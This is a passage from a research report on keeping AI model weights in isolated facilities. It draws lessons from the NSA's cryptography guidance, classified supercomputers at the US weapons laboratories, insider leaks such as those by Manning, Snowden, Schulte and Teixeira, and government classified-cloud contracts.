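Neither the NSA's announcement nor the companies' statement names a weakened algorithm or mentions Type 1 equipment, so it is officially unknown whether the discoveries affect SIPRNet or JWICS links.

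Outside experts have looked for clues in the NSA's technical guidance, which tells operators to search for algorithms missing from its approved lists. The guidance, as quoted in *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026), flags most elliptic curves (a common basis for public-key cryptography) but not the larger curves P-384 and P-521. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers that the popular 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought, while P-384 and RSA, an older public-key method, might be adequate for now. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, was broken.

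Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced. Older NSA guidance had called for P-384 and for RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the new list would probably look much the same without any discovery. Hurst is right that the wording alone can't show whether there was one. Schneier's source somewhat supports Valsorda's reading, though it is secondhand.

Matishak and Martin point out that none of the methods the guidance flags is approved for national security systems. If Valsorda is correct, a classified link that follows the rules should therefore avoid the most suspect curves. Given the audit findings, some links may not follow the rules.

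Type 1 devices that receive their symmetric keys in advance should be less exposed, since they don't use a public-key exchange to create those keys. They may still use digital signatures, which also rely on public-key cryptography, to check that new software is genuine. An attacker who could forge a signature might be able to install altered software on an encryptor. The NSA warns that signature checks built into hardware may be impossible to update, so some equipment will need replacing.

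Commercial systems can also use pre-shared keys, which are loaded in advance, but MeriTalk reports that a Pentagon memo sets deadlines for phasing out these keys and symmetric-key protocols. The memo also bars quantum key distribution, which uses the physics of light to share keys, unless an office obtains an exception.

The government had already planned to replace the older public-key methods. In October the NSA (2026) announced that new commercial equipment for national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and that older systems that don't should be phased out by 2030. The Department of War's strategy requires all the department's systems to support post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030 and generally to use it by the end of 2031.

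New algorithms can't protect traffic that an adversary has already recorded. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. If someone later breaks the method two encryptors used to agree on their key, a recording of the whole exchange could become readable. Revealing an agent's name may still be dangerous after twenty years, whereas stolen weights lose much of their value as better models appear. But an AI company that sends weights between sites would still be relying on the encryption to outlast the model's advantage. If the weights never leave a physically separate site, there is no such recording to decrypt.

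## Classified supercomputers at weapons laboratories since the 1990s

The nuclear weapons laboratories (Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia) have for decades kept their classified supercomputers in guarded buildings with no internet connection. Most of the data in these machines never travels over a public line. They are the best available evidence on whether tens of thousands of closely linked processors can run in isolation.

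### Simulation in place of nuclear tests

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, and then stopped. Until then, designers could adjust a rough computer calculation until it matched a test. After 1992 they had no new tests to match, but the laboratories still had to judge whether the weapons would work as their plutonium and explosives aged.

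The Department of Energy decided to rely on far more detailed simulations, which scientists would check against records of the old tests and against experiments without a nuclear explosion. It began buying computers for this in the mid-1990s. In 2000 the work passed to a new agency inside the department, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The first big machine, ASCI Red at Sandia, passed a trillion calculations per second in 1996. The largest today is more than a million times as fast.

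A simulation of this kind divides a weapon into small zones and advances in tiny time steps. At each step, a processor works out the pressure and temperature in its own zones, then exchanges results with the processors handling neighbouring zones. It can't start the next step until those results arrive. AI training has a similar pattern, so both kinds of machine need very fast internal links.

Smaller zones and more realistic physics multiply the work. Scientists also repeat a simulation many times with slightly different assumptions to find out how uncertain the answer is. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Scaling El Capitan* (2025) gives these large sets of runs as one reason for needing so much computing power, and mentions AI training as another use for the runs.

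### Separate rooms, networks and clearances

The weapons codes and the old test results are mostly Restricted Data, a category that the Atomic Energy Act created for information about nuclear weapons and the materials in them. Restricted Data is secret by law from the moment it exists. The government interprets this to include information that a private citizen works out alone, though it is doubtful how far a court would enforce that. Congress has therefore made a whole field of technical knowledge secret at least once, whoever produces it, but no such law protects an AI company's work.

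To see most of this data, a person must have both a need to know and a Q clearance, the Department of Energy's counterpart to a Top Secret clearance.

Livermore runs three separate networks for its supercomputers, each with its own machines and file systems. Outside collaborators can reach the most open one over the internet. The second carries more sensitive unclassified work, and the third, called the Secure Computing Facility, is for classified work. ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* (2025) describes a reporter's visit to a hall that normally bars phones and all other electronics.

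Los Alamos considers some of its nuclear information too sensitive to keep on any accessible network, even a classified one. Vox's reporter saw the robotic library of magnetic tapes where the laboratory stores it.

These machines are physically air-gapped from the internet, but links connect the three laboratories, and encryptors at each site protect the data in transit. An engineer at Sandia can run a job on a computer at Livermore from a classified terminal, so NNSA can buy one very large machine for all three laboratories. As on SIPRNet, the security of the machine then depends on the terminals and users at every site.

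Isolation also depends on keeping the classified and open networks apart within each site. In the 1990s a Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee, copied files of weapons codes from the classified network to an unclassified one and then to portable tapes. Lee pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling the material, and the government dropped the other 58. Prosecutors never charged Lee with giving anything to another country. The air gap failed to keep the codes on the classified machines because a user with legitimate access could move files across it.

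### Red Storm's switchable middle

Buying separate computers for open and classified work is expensive, and one may sit idle while people wait to use the other. Sandia and the computer maker Cray avoided these problems with Red Storm, which Sandia installed in the winter of 2004.

Red Storm was what its designers called a dual-headed machine, with one end connected to a classified network and the other to an unclassified one. As first built, it had 2,688 computing nodes (the smallest complete computers in such a machine) at each end and 4,992 in the middle. Staff used rows of switch cabinets between the sections to join the middle to one end and physically disconnect it from the other, so about three-quarters of the machine normally served one network and a quarter served the other. They could also give the whole machine to either network.

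Such a switch can leave data behind. Each end of Red Storm had its own disks, which stayed with their own network. The processing cabinets had no hard drives, as Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia-designed supercomputer ranked world's most efficient in two of six categories* explains, so nobody had to move or wipe a disk when the middle section switched networks. The nodes had working memory, but ordinary memory chips lose their contents when the power goes off.

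The arrangement must have been useful in emergencies. In 2008 NNSA lent Red Storm to the Missile Defense Agency to help plan how to shoot down a failing American satellite, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *National Security Computing Center open for business*.

An AI company could use the same idea to move accelerators between a sealed training run and ordinary work. It would have to keep all storage out of the computing racks, but many AI servers come with fast drives inside. It would also have to trust that nothing had altered the firmware, the low-level software on each board, because firmware survives a loss of power.

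### How El Capitan became classified

Livermore assembled and tested its current machine, El Capitan, in an unclassified environment and then moved it to the classified network. The machine does not switch back and forth between the two.

In 2019, NNSA chose Cray to build El Capitan, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) bought Cray soon afterwards. The machine cost $600 million, according to Live Science's *World's fastest supercomputer 'El Capitan' goes online*. Delivery was originally planned for late 2022, but the computing hardware only began to arrive in March 2024.

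In the years in between, the laboratory prepared by building power and cooling for 85 megawatts and, from 2021, connecting small test systems to them. *El Capitan Update* (Draeger, 2025) lists a series of these systems going back to 2020, each with a newer generation of chips from AMD, El Capitan's eventual chip supplier. Programmers could adapt their codes on a few nodes long before El Capitan existed.

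*El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) reports that HPE's own staff installed the hardware, and that the last part came in May 2024. Livermore's administrators got access in June, and the first users followed on the most open of the three networks. HPE ran a long series of tests there, including simulations of fluids and molecules and one program that trains neural networks. The laboratory formally accepted the machine in October 2024.

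Users kept running unclassified work on El Capitan until mid-March 2025. A 97.5-billion-zone simulation of mixing fluids had four times the throughput on 2,048 of El Capitan's nodes that it had on 4,096 nodes of the previous machine, Sierra. Another simulation used 4,096 El Capitan nodes. NNSA had required at least three unclassified codes to run on El Capitan before the laboratory could certify it as ready for classified work.

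El Capitan's move to the classified network started on March 17. Four days earlier, England, Tomaschke and Futral (2025) had warned users in *El Capitan Systems* that the main file system would start empty and that no data would survive. A small group of "friendly early users" would then check that everything still worked, and staff from all three laboratories would bring over their codes. Full production was due in September, about 18 months after the first delivery. El Capitan spent the first 12 of those months outside the classified network.

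Working in this order makes faults easier to find. New supercomputers have many faulty parts and software bugs, and during the open period the manufacturer's engineers can look for them without clearances or special procedures and send error logs back to the company. This work is slower after the move. However, an attacker may also find the machine easier to reach during the open period. Starting with an empty file system gets rid of malicious files but not altered firmware.

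The same order would suit an AI cluster even better, because a new cluster contains no trained weights and so has little to steal while engineers fix it. The company could close the site just before training starts, as long as it first checked the firmware and reinstalled the software.

### Size, power and an open sibling

TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), from the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, lists El Capitan at 1.809 exaflops (1.809 billion billion calculations per second), with a power draw of 29.7 megawatts. The machine's 11.34 million listed cores correspond to about 45,000 AMD MI300A accelerators, each counted as 252 cores. That is over seven times the number of GPUs that Reflection AI used to pretrain Beam, though the largest commercial clusters are now far bigger.

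The main supercomputer ranking uses very precise arithmetic, which physics simulations need but AI training mostly doesn't. On a separate test that allows less precise numbers, El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops and ranked first in June 2026. Nothing in its hardware would prevent it from training a large model.

El Capitan led the main TOP500 ranking from November 2024 until June 2026, when a Chinese machine, LineShine, overtook it. El Capitan was still second in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

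Livermore also bought a smaller machine of the same design, Tuolumne, for open science. Tuolumne has 1,152 nodes, about a tenth as many as El Capitan, and was the tenth-fastest computer in the world in early 2025. A third and much smaller machine, RZAdams, is on the middle network. Programmers can write and test unclassified parts of their codes on these two machines, and engineers at HPE and AMD can use them to reproduce faults without entering the classified side. An AI company with an isolated cluster would probably want a smaller open machine of the same design for the same reasons, and a tenth of the size may be enough for most debugging. However, some faults appear only at full scale, and engineers would have to study those on the isolated cluster.

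### Venado and the OpenAI model

Los Alamos opened its supercomputer Venado in April 2024 and used it for open science in its first year. Venado has 2,560 NVIDIA chips that each combine a processor with a GPU, and 920 processors without a GPU. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says the plan was always to move Venado to a secure network.

In January 2025, Los Alamos and OpenAI agreed to put one of OpenAI's reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer for scientists from all three weapons laboratories. OpenAI worked with Microsoft on the installation. Vox reports that in May an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model. By late August, Los Alamos had announced that o3 was running on Venado and that the machine was on a classified network.

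Accounts differ on when Venado changed networks. Vox dates the move to August, but the laboratory said that month that it had happened "earlier this year", and a mid-May article from the laboratory described it as under way. If Vox is right, the weights spent up to three months on a less protected network before the machine became classified.

A finished model can be carried in briefcases, so moving one into or out of an air-gapped network takes little effort. This is presumably why guards accompanied the briefcases.

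Scientists use o3 from their desktop computers much as other people use a chatbot. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was immediately overwhelming. The laboratory's administrators control the machine, and OpenAI can't monitor from outside how people use the model. OpenAI therefore relies on the laboratory to protect the model's weights.

Venado is an example of running a finished model, OpenAI's o3, in isolation. OpenAI trained o3 elsewhere, so Venado is not evidence that a company could train a leading model on such a machine.

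The move also cut off several open research projects. Vox describes this as a big reason for buying two new machines, one for weapons work and one for more open science.

### Systems announced or delivered in 2026

HPE will build those two machines, called Mission and Vision, with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. Vox reported in April that they were expected that summer, but in July NNSA (2026) gave 2027 and 2028 as the dates for full deployment. Mission will run only classified work, according to a laboratory announcement reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *SC25*. A third Los Alamos system, Veritas, is planned with the same chips.

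Los Alamos is again starting with small systems. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) expected a single server with the new processor in the summer, for testing, and a two-rack system called Starlight, the first part of Mission, later in the year.

At Livermore, the Lynx cluster had entered production by June 2026. Its network comes from the American company Cornelis, whose research NNSA helped fund. A Livermore official said in Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026) that Lynx will handle some classified work. The official described ordinary simulation as its "bread and butter" and said the laboratory was still working out how to use AI with it.

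NNSA has also begun to use commercial cloud services for weapons information. In June 2026, it announced a cloud with Amazon for Restricted Data classified up to Secret (NNSA, 2026).

### Repairing and destroying hardware

Before a machine becomes classified, the manufacturer can replace failed parts much as it would for any other customer. Afterwards, anyone who works on it needs a clearance or an escort, and removing anything from the room is harder.

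Classified sites typically deal with this by keeping a stock of spare parts and training their own staff to swap them. The manufacturer supplies a statement of volatility, which lists the components that keep data when the power is off. Memory modules lose their data, so the site may be able to release a broken one once it has been without power for long enough. Drives have to stay at the site because they keep theirs. Many boards also have small flash chips for firmware, and security staff have to decide whether any user data could have reached them.

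Isolation complicates diagnosing faults more than replacing failed parts. When a program crashes, the system may save a copy of its memory so that engineers can find the cause. On a weapons machine, that copy could include part of a bomb design, so a trained reviewer has to examine it before anyone sends it to the manufacturer. A large copy may be impossible to review, in which case the manufacturer's engineer has to examine it at the laboratory, or the laboratory has to reproduce the fault on an unclassified machine.

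Storage has the strictest rules. Overwriting a classified drive does not make it safe to release, so the NSA requires staff to grind solid-state drives into particles of about two millimetres. For magnetic disks, staff must apply a strong magnetic field and then physically damage the disk.

This work has to be repeated often. Vox reports that a supercomputer at Los Alamos now lasts three to five years, compared with five or six in the past. Livermore retired Sierra and its two siblings in 2025, and in *LC User Meeting*, Gonsiorowski (2025) told users to move their data before the file systems shut down at 8 a.m. on November 3. El Capitan will add to the work because, unlike Red Storm, it has fast storage close to its computing nodes.

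The laboratories also have to account for every disk until they destroy it. In July 2004 Los Alamos stopped most of its work after an inventory found two classified disks missing. Months later, investigators concluded that the disks had never existed and that someone had created only their labels. The government then pushed its laboratories towards desktop computers without removable disks, which leave far fewer items to track.

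A company could adopt nearly all of this without any government powers. Accelerators make up most of an AI cluster's cost, and their main memory loses its contents without power, so the company might still be able to return broken ones under warranty. It would have to destroy the drives that had held checkpoints, but drives are cheap by comparison. It could also encrypt the drives from the start, so that a misplaced one would be useless without the key.

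### A small group of users and long-lived codes

The Department of Energy has kept buying classified supercomputers for three decades, through NNSA since 2000, and it would hardly have done so if isolation kept these very large, tightly linked machines from doing useful work. Outsiders can't tell how much working time the laboratories lose to isolation, because the laboratories publish little about breakdowns or delays on the classified side.

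But the laboratories have advantages an AI company lacks. The users of El Capitan are mostly weapons scientists at three sites who already have clearances and often stay for their whole careers. They apply for computer time in planned campaigns. Their programs also change slowly. Ares, one of Livermore's main simulation codes, is about 30 years old, according to Draeger. It has around 5,000 loops (pieces of code that repeat a calculation) and uses more than 60 outside libraries. When Livermore switched to GPUs, the Ares team could neither stop using the code nor rewrite large parts of it, so they adapted it gradually. A laboratory that plans such changes years ahead can work with a slow procedure for bringing in new software.

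Pretraining uses prepared data and frozen code, so it resembles a long weapons simulation fairly closely. Reinforcement learning resembles one less, and research is probably the hardest to do under a weapons laboratory's security rules. AI researchers try new code every day, and a company could fall behind its competitors if each change had to wait for a security review.

The work also differs in who uses the results. A weapons simulation produces findings for other people with clearances, so the findings can stay on classified networks indefinitely. An AI company trains a model to sell access to it. Once training ends, the company has to either move the weights to the computers that serve its customers or let customers' questions into the isolated site and the answers out.

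## Leaks by authorised users, 2010 to 2023

Authorised users caused nearly all the publicly known compromises of the government's isolated networks. Official inquiries examined four large cases in some detail.

| Person | Role and access | Amount | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning | Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, cleared for compartmented intelligence | More than 700,000 documents | About four months after the first upload |
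| Edward Snowden | Contractor and systems administrator at the NSA | About 1.5 million documents | Almost 11 months after mass downloading began |
| Joshua Schulte | Software developer at the CIA | Between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes | About a year |
| Jack Teixeira | Computer technician in the Air National Guard, with access to JWICS | More than 40 images posted online | More than a year, by prosecutors' account |

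Some of these figures are more reliable than others. MPR News' *Manning's conviction, 35-year sentence upheld* (2014) gives Manning's total. The House Intelligence Committee's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) gives Snowden's, but he has said the government's count is too high, and the committee interviewed neither him nor his NSA colleagues. The Washington Times (2023) figure for Teixeira counts the images he posted, not everything he looked at.

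In *United States v. Manning* (FindLaw), the Army appeals court traced the diplomatic cables and the Guantanamo files that Manning leaked to SIPRNet, although people often describe the leak as a breach of JWICS. Snowden took documents from NSA networks and Schulte from a CIA one, so only Teixeira's leak clearly came mainly from JWICS.

### Manning and Snowden

Manning's superiors had warnings before the unit left for Iraq. *Investigations* (O'Brien, 2012) collects press reports and testimony about the Army's inquiry, led by Lieutenant General Robert Caslen. Officials told reporters that a direct supervisor had advised against sending Manning, and that senior officers ignored this because the unit was short of analysts. In Iraq, each commander apparently assumed that someone else was dealing with the problem. CBS News reported that supervisors did not follow the procedures for overseeing the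 secure room where Manning worked. The officer responsible for the unit's computer security testified that Caslen had sent him a letter for failing to make sure the room was properly certified.

Much of this comes from anonymous officials. On the record, the Army told The Washington Times (2013) only that it had taken "appropriate action" against 15 people named in Caslen's report.

The Pentagon also carried out two wider reviews, which its officials described to the Senate in *Joint Statement for the Record* (Takai and Ferguson, 2011). SIPRNet then had 400,000 to 500,000 users in the department, at about 2,000 locations. Large amounts of data on it had little or no access control, partly because agencies had made their files more widely available after the September 11 attacks. Units in the field relied too heavily on removable media such as discs, and the department had limited ability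 to detect unusual behaviour on its classified networks. The Army identified Manning because someone Manning had confided in went to the authorities. By then WikiLeaks had published some of the material.

Snowden had more technical power than Manning because systems administrators have privileged access, the extra rights needed to maintain computers. In an August 2016 audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General found that before the leak the NSA did not know how many people had privileged access, which staff tracked in a spreadsheet updated by hand. The agency's list of data transfer agents, the people allowed to move data on and off its systems with removable media, had become corrupted in the months before the breach. Without reliable records of either group, the NSA could not have identified who was able to do what Snowden did.

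Snowden's managers knew he was a difficult employee. The House Intelligence Committee found that an earlier supervisor had recorded six counselling sessions in about six months, and that his mass downloading began a few weeks after an argument with NSA managers. But many employees argue with their managers and few of them leak, so the significance of these incidents would have been harder to see in 2012 than it was afterwards.

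### The CIA's development network

Schulte's case is the closest to an AI company's situation. CIA programmers used a closed network called DevLAN, separate from the agency's main office network, to write tools for breaking into foreign computers. DevLAN held a source code repository and an internal site for sharing documents, and an isolated AI research cluster would need much the same.

On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had the CIA's hacking tools. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (October 2017) calls the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. Parts of the report are public because it became evidence in a 2020 trial and Senator Ron Wyden then got a redacted copy from the Justice Department, as his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity* explains. The task force wrote for readers inside the agency, which makes its bluntness easier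 to believe. The released text does not name the thief, but a jury convicted Joshua Schulte over the leak in 2022.

The task force found that daily security on DevLAN had become "woefully lax." Users shared administrator-level passwords, removable media had no effective controls, and old data remained available indefinitely. The agency had not compartmented most of its sensitive cyber weapons, so the need-to-know rule did little to restrict access among the people who built them.

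The CIA also did not monitor user activity on DevLAN or keep a robust record of activity on its servers, so it could not tell how much data it had lost. The upper end of the task force's estimate is almost 190 times the lower end, though Schneier, in *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*, relays an account that the agency later became more certain of the amount. The weights of Reflection AI's Beam model take up one terabyte, which is more than the low estimate but less than a thirtieth of the high one. A company with records this poor might not know whether someone had taken its model.

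The CIA had certified and accredited DevLAN, and the network met all the agency's requirements at the time of the theft. An AI company that followed those requirements exactly would have had the same weakness.

The requirements were weak because the CIA did not oversee all its networks in the same way. It began monitoring its main office network early, but it let the units that ran "mission systems" such as DevLAN decide how far to police themselves, after they argued that they needed the freedom to work quickly. No single officer had the power to ensure that every system was secure, so nobody was accountable when one was not. Security reviews and training concentrated on administrators of the main network and missed developers with extraordinary access to other systems.

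The task force attributed much of this to a culture that had "prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security." The CIA's programmers were under pressure to deliver new tools, as AI researchers are to deliver new models. Isolation may even make the problem worse if people working in isolation come to feel they need fewer rules among themselves. The task force did not say this about DevLAN, but it found that the CIA had been slow to extend monitoring to systems off its main network.

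The task force believed with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have DevLAN's "Gold folder," which held the finished versions of the tools. The folder was better protected than the rest of the network, and its size, several terabytes, made it harder to export. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools even though the folder held newer ones that were easier to exploit. The case gives only weak support to RAND's view that size helps to protect model weights, because nobody can separate the effect of the folder's size from that of its better protection, and Beam's weights are smaller than the folder was.

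The task force wanted the CIA to separate its hacking tools, the knowledge behind them and the people who worked on them, and to enforce need-to-know strictly. Groves had done roughly the same with factory work in the 1940s. At the CIA, this would have hindered programmers who reused each other's code.

### Teixeira and the technician's access

Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence wing in Massachusetts and posted classified material, mostly about the war in Ukraine, on the chat service Discord. The Air Force inspector general found that he acted alone, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Details Data Access Reforms in Discord Leak Report*. The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit* notes that the inquiry also covered organisations outside his unit.

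The inspector general blamed a "lack of supervision" and found that people in the chain of command had not taken proper action. Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023) reports that the leak also happened partly because staff confused access to a classified system with a need to know what was on it. A technician needs access to a system to repair it, but seldom needs to read the intelligence stored there. Many people in the unit disregarded this distinction. The Air Force disciplined 15 people and removed the wing's commander.

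Snowden and Teixeira both had access because they maintained computer systems. An AI cluster needs many maintenance staff, who could pose a greater risk to the model weights than researchers do unless the company encrypts or separates the weights so that maintenance does not expose them.

### What the government changed

The Pentagon acted on removable media first. By March 2011 it had disabled writing to such media on about 88% of SIPRNet machines. The rest kept the ability because commanders needed it, but under strict controls, such as requiring two people to be present. Software immediately reported each permitted copy and each forbidden attempt. Takai and Ferguson also promised smart cards for half a million users, to identify who was requesting each file.

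They warned that better identification would not settle who should see what. The department could stop a financial analyst from opening large amounts of intelligence, but a general intelligence analyst would still need enormous amounts to do the job. Manning was a general intelligence analyst, so the controls might have made it harder to carry the files out but could not have removed Manning's access to them.

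In October 2011 President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which the White House tied to the WikiLeaks disclosures. It required each agency that uses classified networks to appoint a senior official responsible for protecting them and to set up an insider-threat program. Such a program usually combines computer records, personnel files and security reports in the hope of spotting patterns that no single office could see. Under the order, agencies must also assess their own compliance, report the results every year and give outside assessors the information they need.

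After Snowden's leaks, the NSA started 40 projects under the name Secure the Net. It planned to reduce the number of administrators and data transfer agents, monitor administrators' activity, and require two people to be present in data centers and machine rooms. Administrators would also have to prove their identity in two ways to log in.

After the Teixeira leak, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a 45-day security review of the whole department. In July 2023 he told the department's components to confirm who still needed access to compartmented intelligence, keep better track of Top Secret material and plan for equipment that detects electronic devices in secure rooms. He also ordered the creation of a new office to oversee insider-threat work and user monitoring.

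### Evidence on whether the changes worked

The best public evidence comes from the NSA audit and is discouraging. In June 2015 the agency told Congress that it had finished 34 of the 40 projects. The Department of Defense Inspector General then examined seven that mattered most for privileged access. It found that the NSA had carried out two effectively, two partly, and three ineffectively or not at all.

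The NSA was supposed to reduce its numbers of administrators and data transfer agents. It revoked many people's rights and made them reapply, which showed who had them. It then reported this first reliable count as a reduction, although it had no reliable earlier figure for comparison. Both numbers later rose. The two-person rule for data centers was also not fully in place, and auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. Government Executive (2017) quotes their conclusion that the work "did not fully meet the intent" of reducing the danger from insiders.

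The NSA called its progress "a good news story." It said that it had acted urgently, that its missions changed daily and that no measure could remove the risk entirely. The inspector general accepted that the projects had reduced some of the risk. But the NSA had not decided beforehand how to measure success, so it could not show how much the risk had fallen.

The Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon's record was also mixed, according to Homeland Security Today. The House Intelligence Committee noted in 2016 that the CIA still did not require a second proof of identity, such as a physical token, from ordinary or privileged users. When the task force's report came out in 2020, a CIA spokesman declined to comment on it, telling SecurityWeek only that the agency works to adopt the best technology. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the CIA fixed DevLAN's successors.

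The later leaks do not prove that the reforms were useless. Schulte stole from a network that the CIA had not yet brought under the new monitoring, so the theft is stronger evidence of incomplete coverage than of a flaw in the monitoring itself. Nobody publishes a count of the leaks that these programs stopped.

Teixeira leaked far fewer documents than Manning or Snowden. Controls on bulk copying may be part of the reason, though he may not have wanted more. If the controls did help, that is encouraging for AI companies, because a few dozen pages of numbers from a weights file would be almost useless.

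### Thefts that nobody discovered

None of these agencies is publicly known to have caught its leaker through its own monitoring. An informant reported Manning, and the other three cases came to light after the material appeared in public. The CIA task force admitted that if a state had taken the data and not published it, "we might still be unaware of the loss." It said the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems.

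The public record is therefore skewed towards people who wanted an audience. John Walker's spy ring in the Navy, which didn't want one, lasted for more than 15 years. The record is also skewed towards insiders, because a foreign service that broke into JWICS from outside would want to hide it, and the government might keep the discovery secret. The lack of known break-ins is consistent with strong isolation, but also with break-ins that nobody noticed or announced.

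A state that stole model weights would probably keep the theft secret, as Walker's customers did, rather than publish the weights, as WikiLeaks might, because it could then run the model privately and steal the next one. An AI company could therefore infer very little from a year without a known leak unless its monitoring could have detected one. The company could test its monitoring by having its own staff attempt harmless thefts and counting how many are caught.

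## Classified cloud contracts, 2013 to 2026

In February 2013, the CIA hired Amazon to run a cloud for the intelligence agencies. This put Amazon's staff in charge of machines for some of the government's most sensitive data. Other large cloud companies later won similar work, and the Pentagon has published detailed terms for one of these contracts. AI developers often rent computers from the same companies, so they could ask for many of the same terms.

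| Contract | Buyer | Award | Suppliers | Maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2S | CIA, for the intelligence agencies | February 2013 | Amazon | $600 million over the base period |
| JEDI | Pentagon | October 2019, cancelled July 2021 | Microsoft | $10 billion |
| C2E | CIA, for the intelligence agencies | November 2020 | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle | Unpublished, probably tens of billions of dollars |
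| WildandStormy | NSA | 2021, and again in 2022 after a protest | Amazon | About $10 billion |
| JWCC | Pentagon | December 2022 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | $9 billion |
| JWCC UCM Core | Pentagon | Bids due October 2026 | Several, not yet chosen | $21.6 billion |

### Amazon's cloud for the CIA

According to GAO's *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), the CIA's C2S contract required the winner to install a copy of its existing public cloud on government premises, change it where necessary, and operate it, rather than design a new system for intelligence work. The company had 270 days to get the cloud working.

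Five companies bid. AT&T and Microsoft protested against the qualification rules before the CIA had chosen a winner, and the CIA removed the wording they objected to. The final choice was between Amazon and IBM. The CIA put the cost of Amazon's bid at $148 million and IBM's at $94 million, but it chose Amazon because it rated IBM's technical demonstration marginal and its overall risk high. IBM's final proposal suggested that its public cloud could not automatically add computers when a customer's own program needed them. IBM's low price also came with a larger guaranteed payment and a right to ask for new terms after the second year if sales were poor.

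IBM protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which rules on disputes over federal contracts. One of its complaints concerned a hypothetical job that bidders had to price, which involved processing 100 terabytes of data on a large cluster. Like the other bidders, IBM first priced the job as running all year, but its final bid covered only a single run. The CIA scaled that price up to 243 runs. GAO objected that the CIA didn't know how many runs Amazon's price included, so it had no common basis for comparing the two prices. GAO recommended that the CIA reopen negotiations.

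The CIA agreed to do so, and Amazon sued. Wheeler (2013), in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States*, ruled for Amazon, mainly because IBM had no chance of winning, so the alleged mistakes could not have harmed it. The judge also concluded that IBM had apparently changed its price so that it would have grounds to protest if it lost. IBM strongly denied this. CIO's *Judge hits IBM in CIA cloud case* (2013) reported that IBM was not expected to appeal.

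The second part of IBM's protest is more relevant to AI companies. The CIA required the supplier to certify that it would ensure all the software it provided was virus-free. After winning, Amazon negotiated a change that limited this promise to software it had developed itself. GAO considered this an unfair concession to one bidder, while the judge agreed with the CIA that the clause was redundant. Amazon did not want to vouch for other companies' code, and a training cluster runs a great deal of it. An AI company that rents an isolated cluster would probably have to check that code itself or accept the risk.

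The dispute lasted almost eight months from the award to the ruling, and Amazon's work was on hold for part of that time. A single-winner contract makes such disputes more likely, because the loser may have to wait years for another chance. This contract also left intelligence agencies with Amazon as their only commercial Top Secret cloud provider for several years.

### Five suppliers for the intelligence agencies

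The CIA's next contract, Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), could run for 15 years and covers unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work. Its five suppliers, including IBM, compete for individual orders. An agency unhappy with one supplier's prices or technology can give its next order to another, although moving work already running is harder.

The NSA still wanted one supplier for its largest project. In 2021 it chose Amazon for a contract code-named WildandStormy, to help move its intelligence data from its own systems to a commercial cloud. Microsoft protested, and GAO found that parts of the NSA's evaluation were unreasonable. The NSA reevaluated the bids and again chose Amazon. Its reasons for wanting a single supplier are mostly secret, but having one would presumably make it easier for analysts to search one very large collection of data.

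AI training has a similar constraint. A company can spread different jobs across several clouds, but the accelerators in one training run need very fast links to each other, so a single run usually depends on one supplier.

### The Pentagon's cancelled contract

In 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for JEDI (Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure), a contract that would give one company up to ten years of work. Officials defended the single award partly by arguing that making several vendors compete for every order would be slow.

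Oracle, which had little chance of winning, challenged the contract before the Pentagon had chosen anyone. *Massive Pentagon cloud contract could be awarded soon* (Eversden, 2019) reported that by June 2019 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, was warning that further delay would harm troops and hinder military commands' plans. Microsoft won the contract that October. Amazon then sued, alleging that President Trump had improperly influenced the choice. In February 2020 a judge stopped the work because the Pentagon had probably misjudged Microsoft's storage in one of the pricing scenarios. IBM had raised a similar issue in 2013.

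The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021, saying its needs had changed, but Oracle's lawsuit over the contract was still pending. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2021), Oracle America complained that a lower court had accepted the Pentagon's view that violations of a criminal conflict-of-interest law had not tainted the bidding. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2021.

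The single award was supposed to save time, but it delayed the Pentagon by about three years. When the court stopped Microsoft's work, the Pentagon had no second vendor under the contract. A private company can choose suppliers without a public competition, so it would not face this kind of lawsuit. But it could lose its only isolated site through a commercial dispute, a bankruptcy or a fire.

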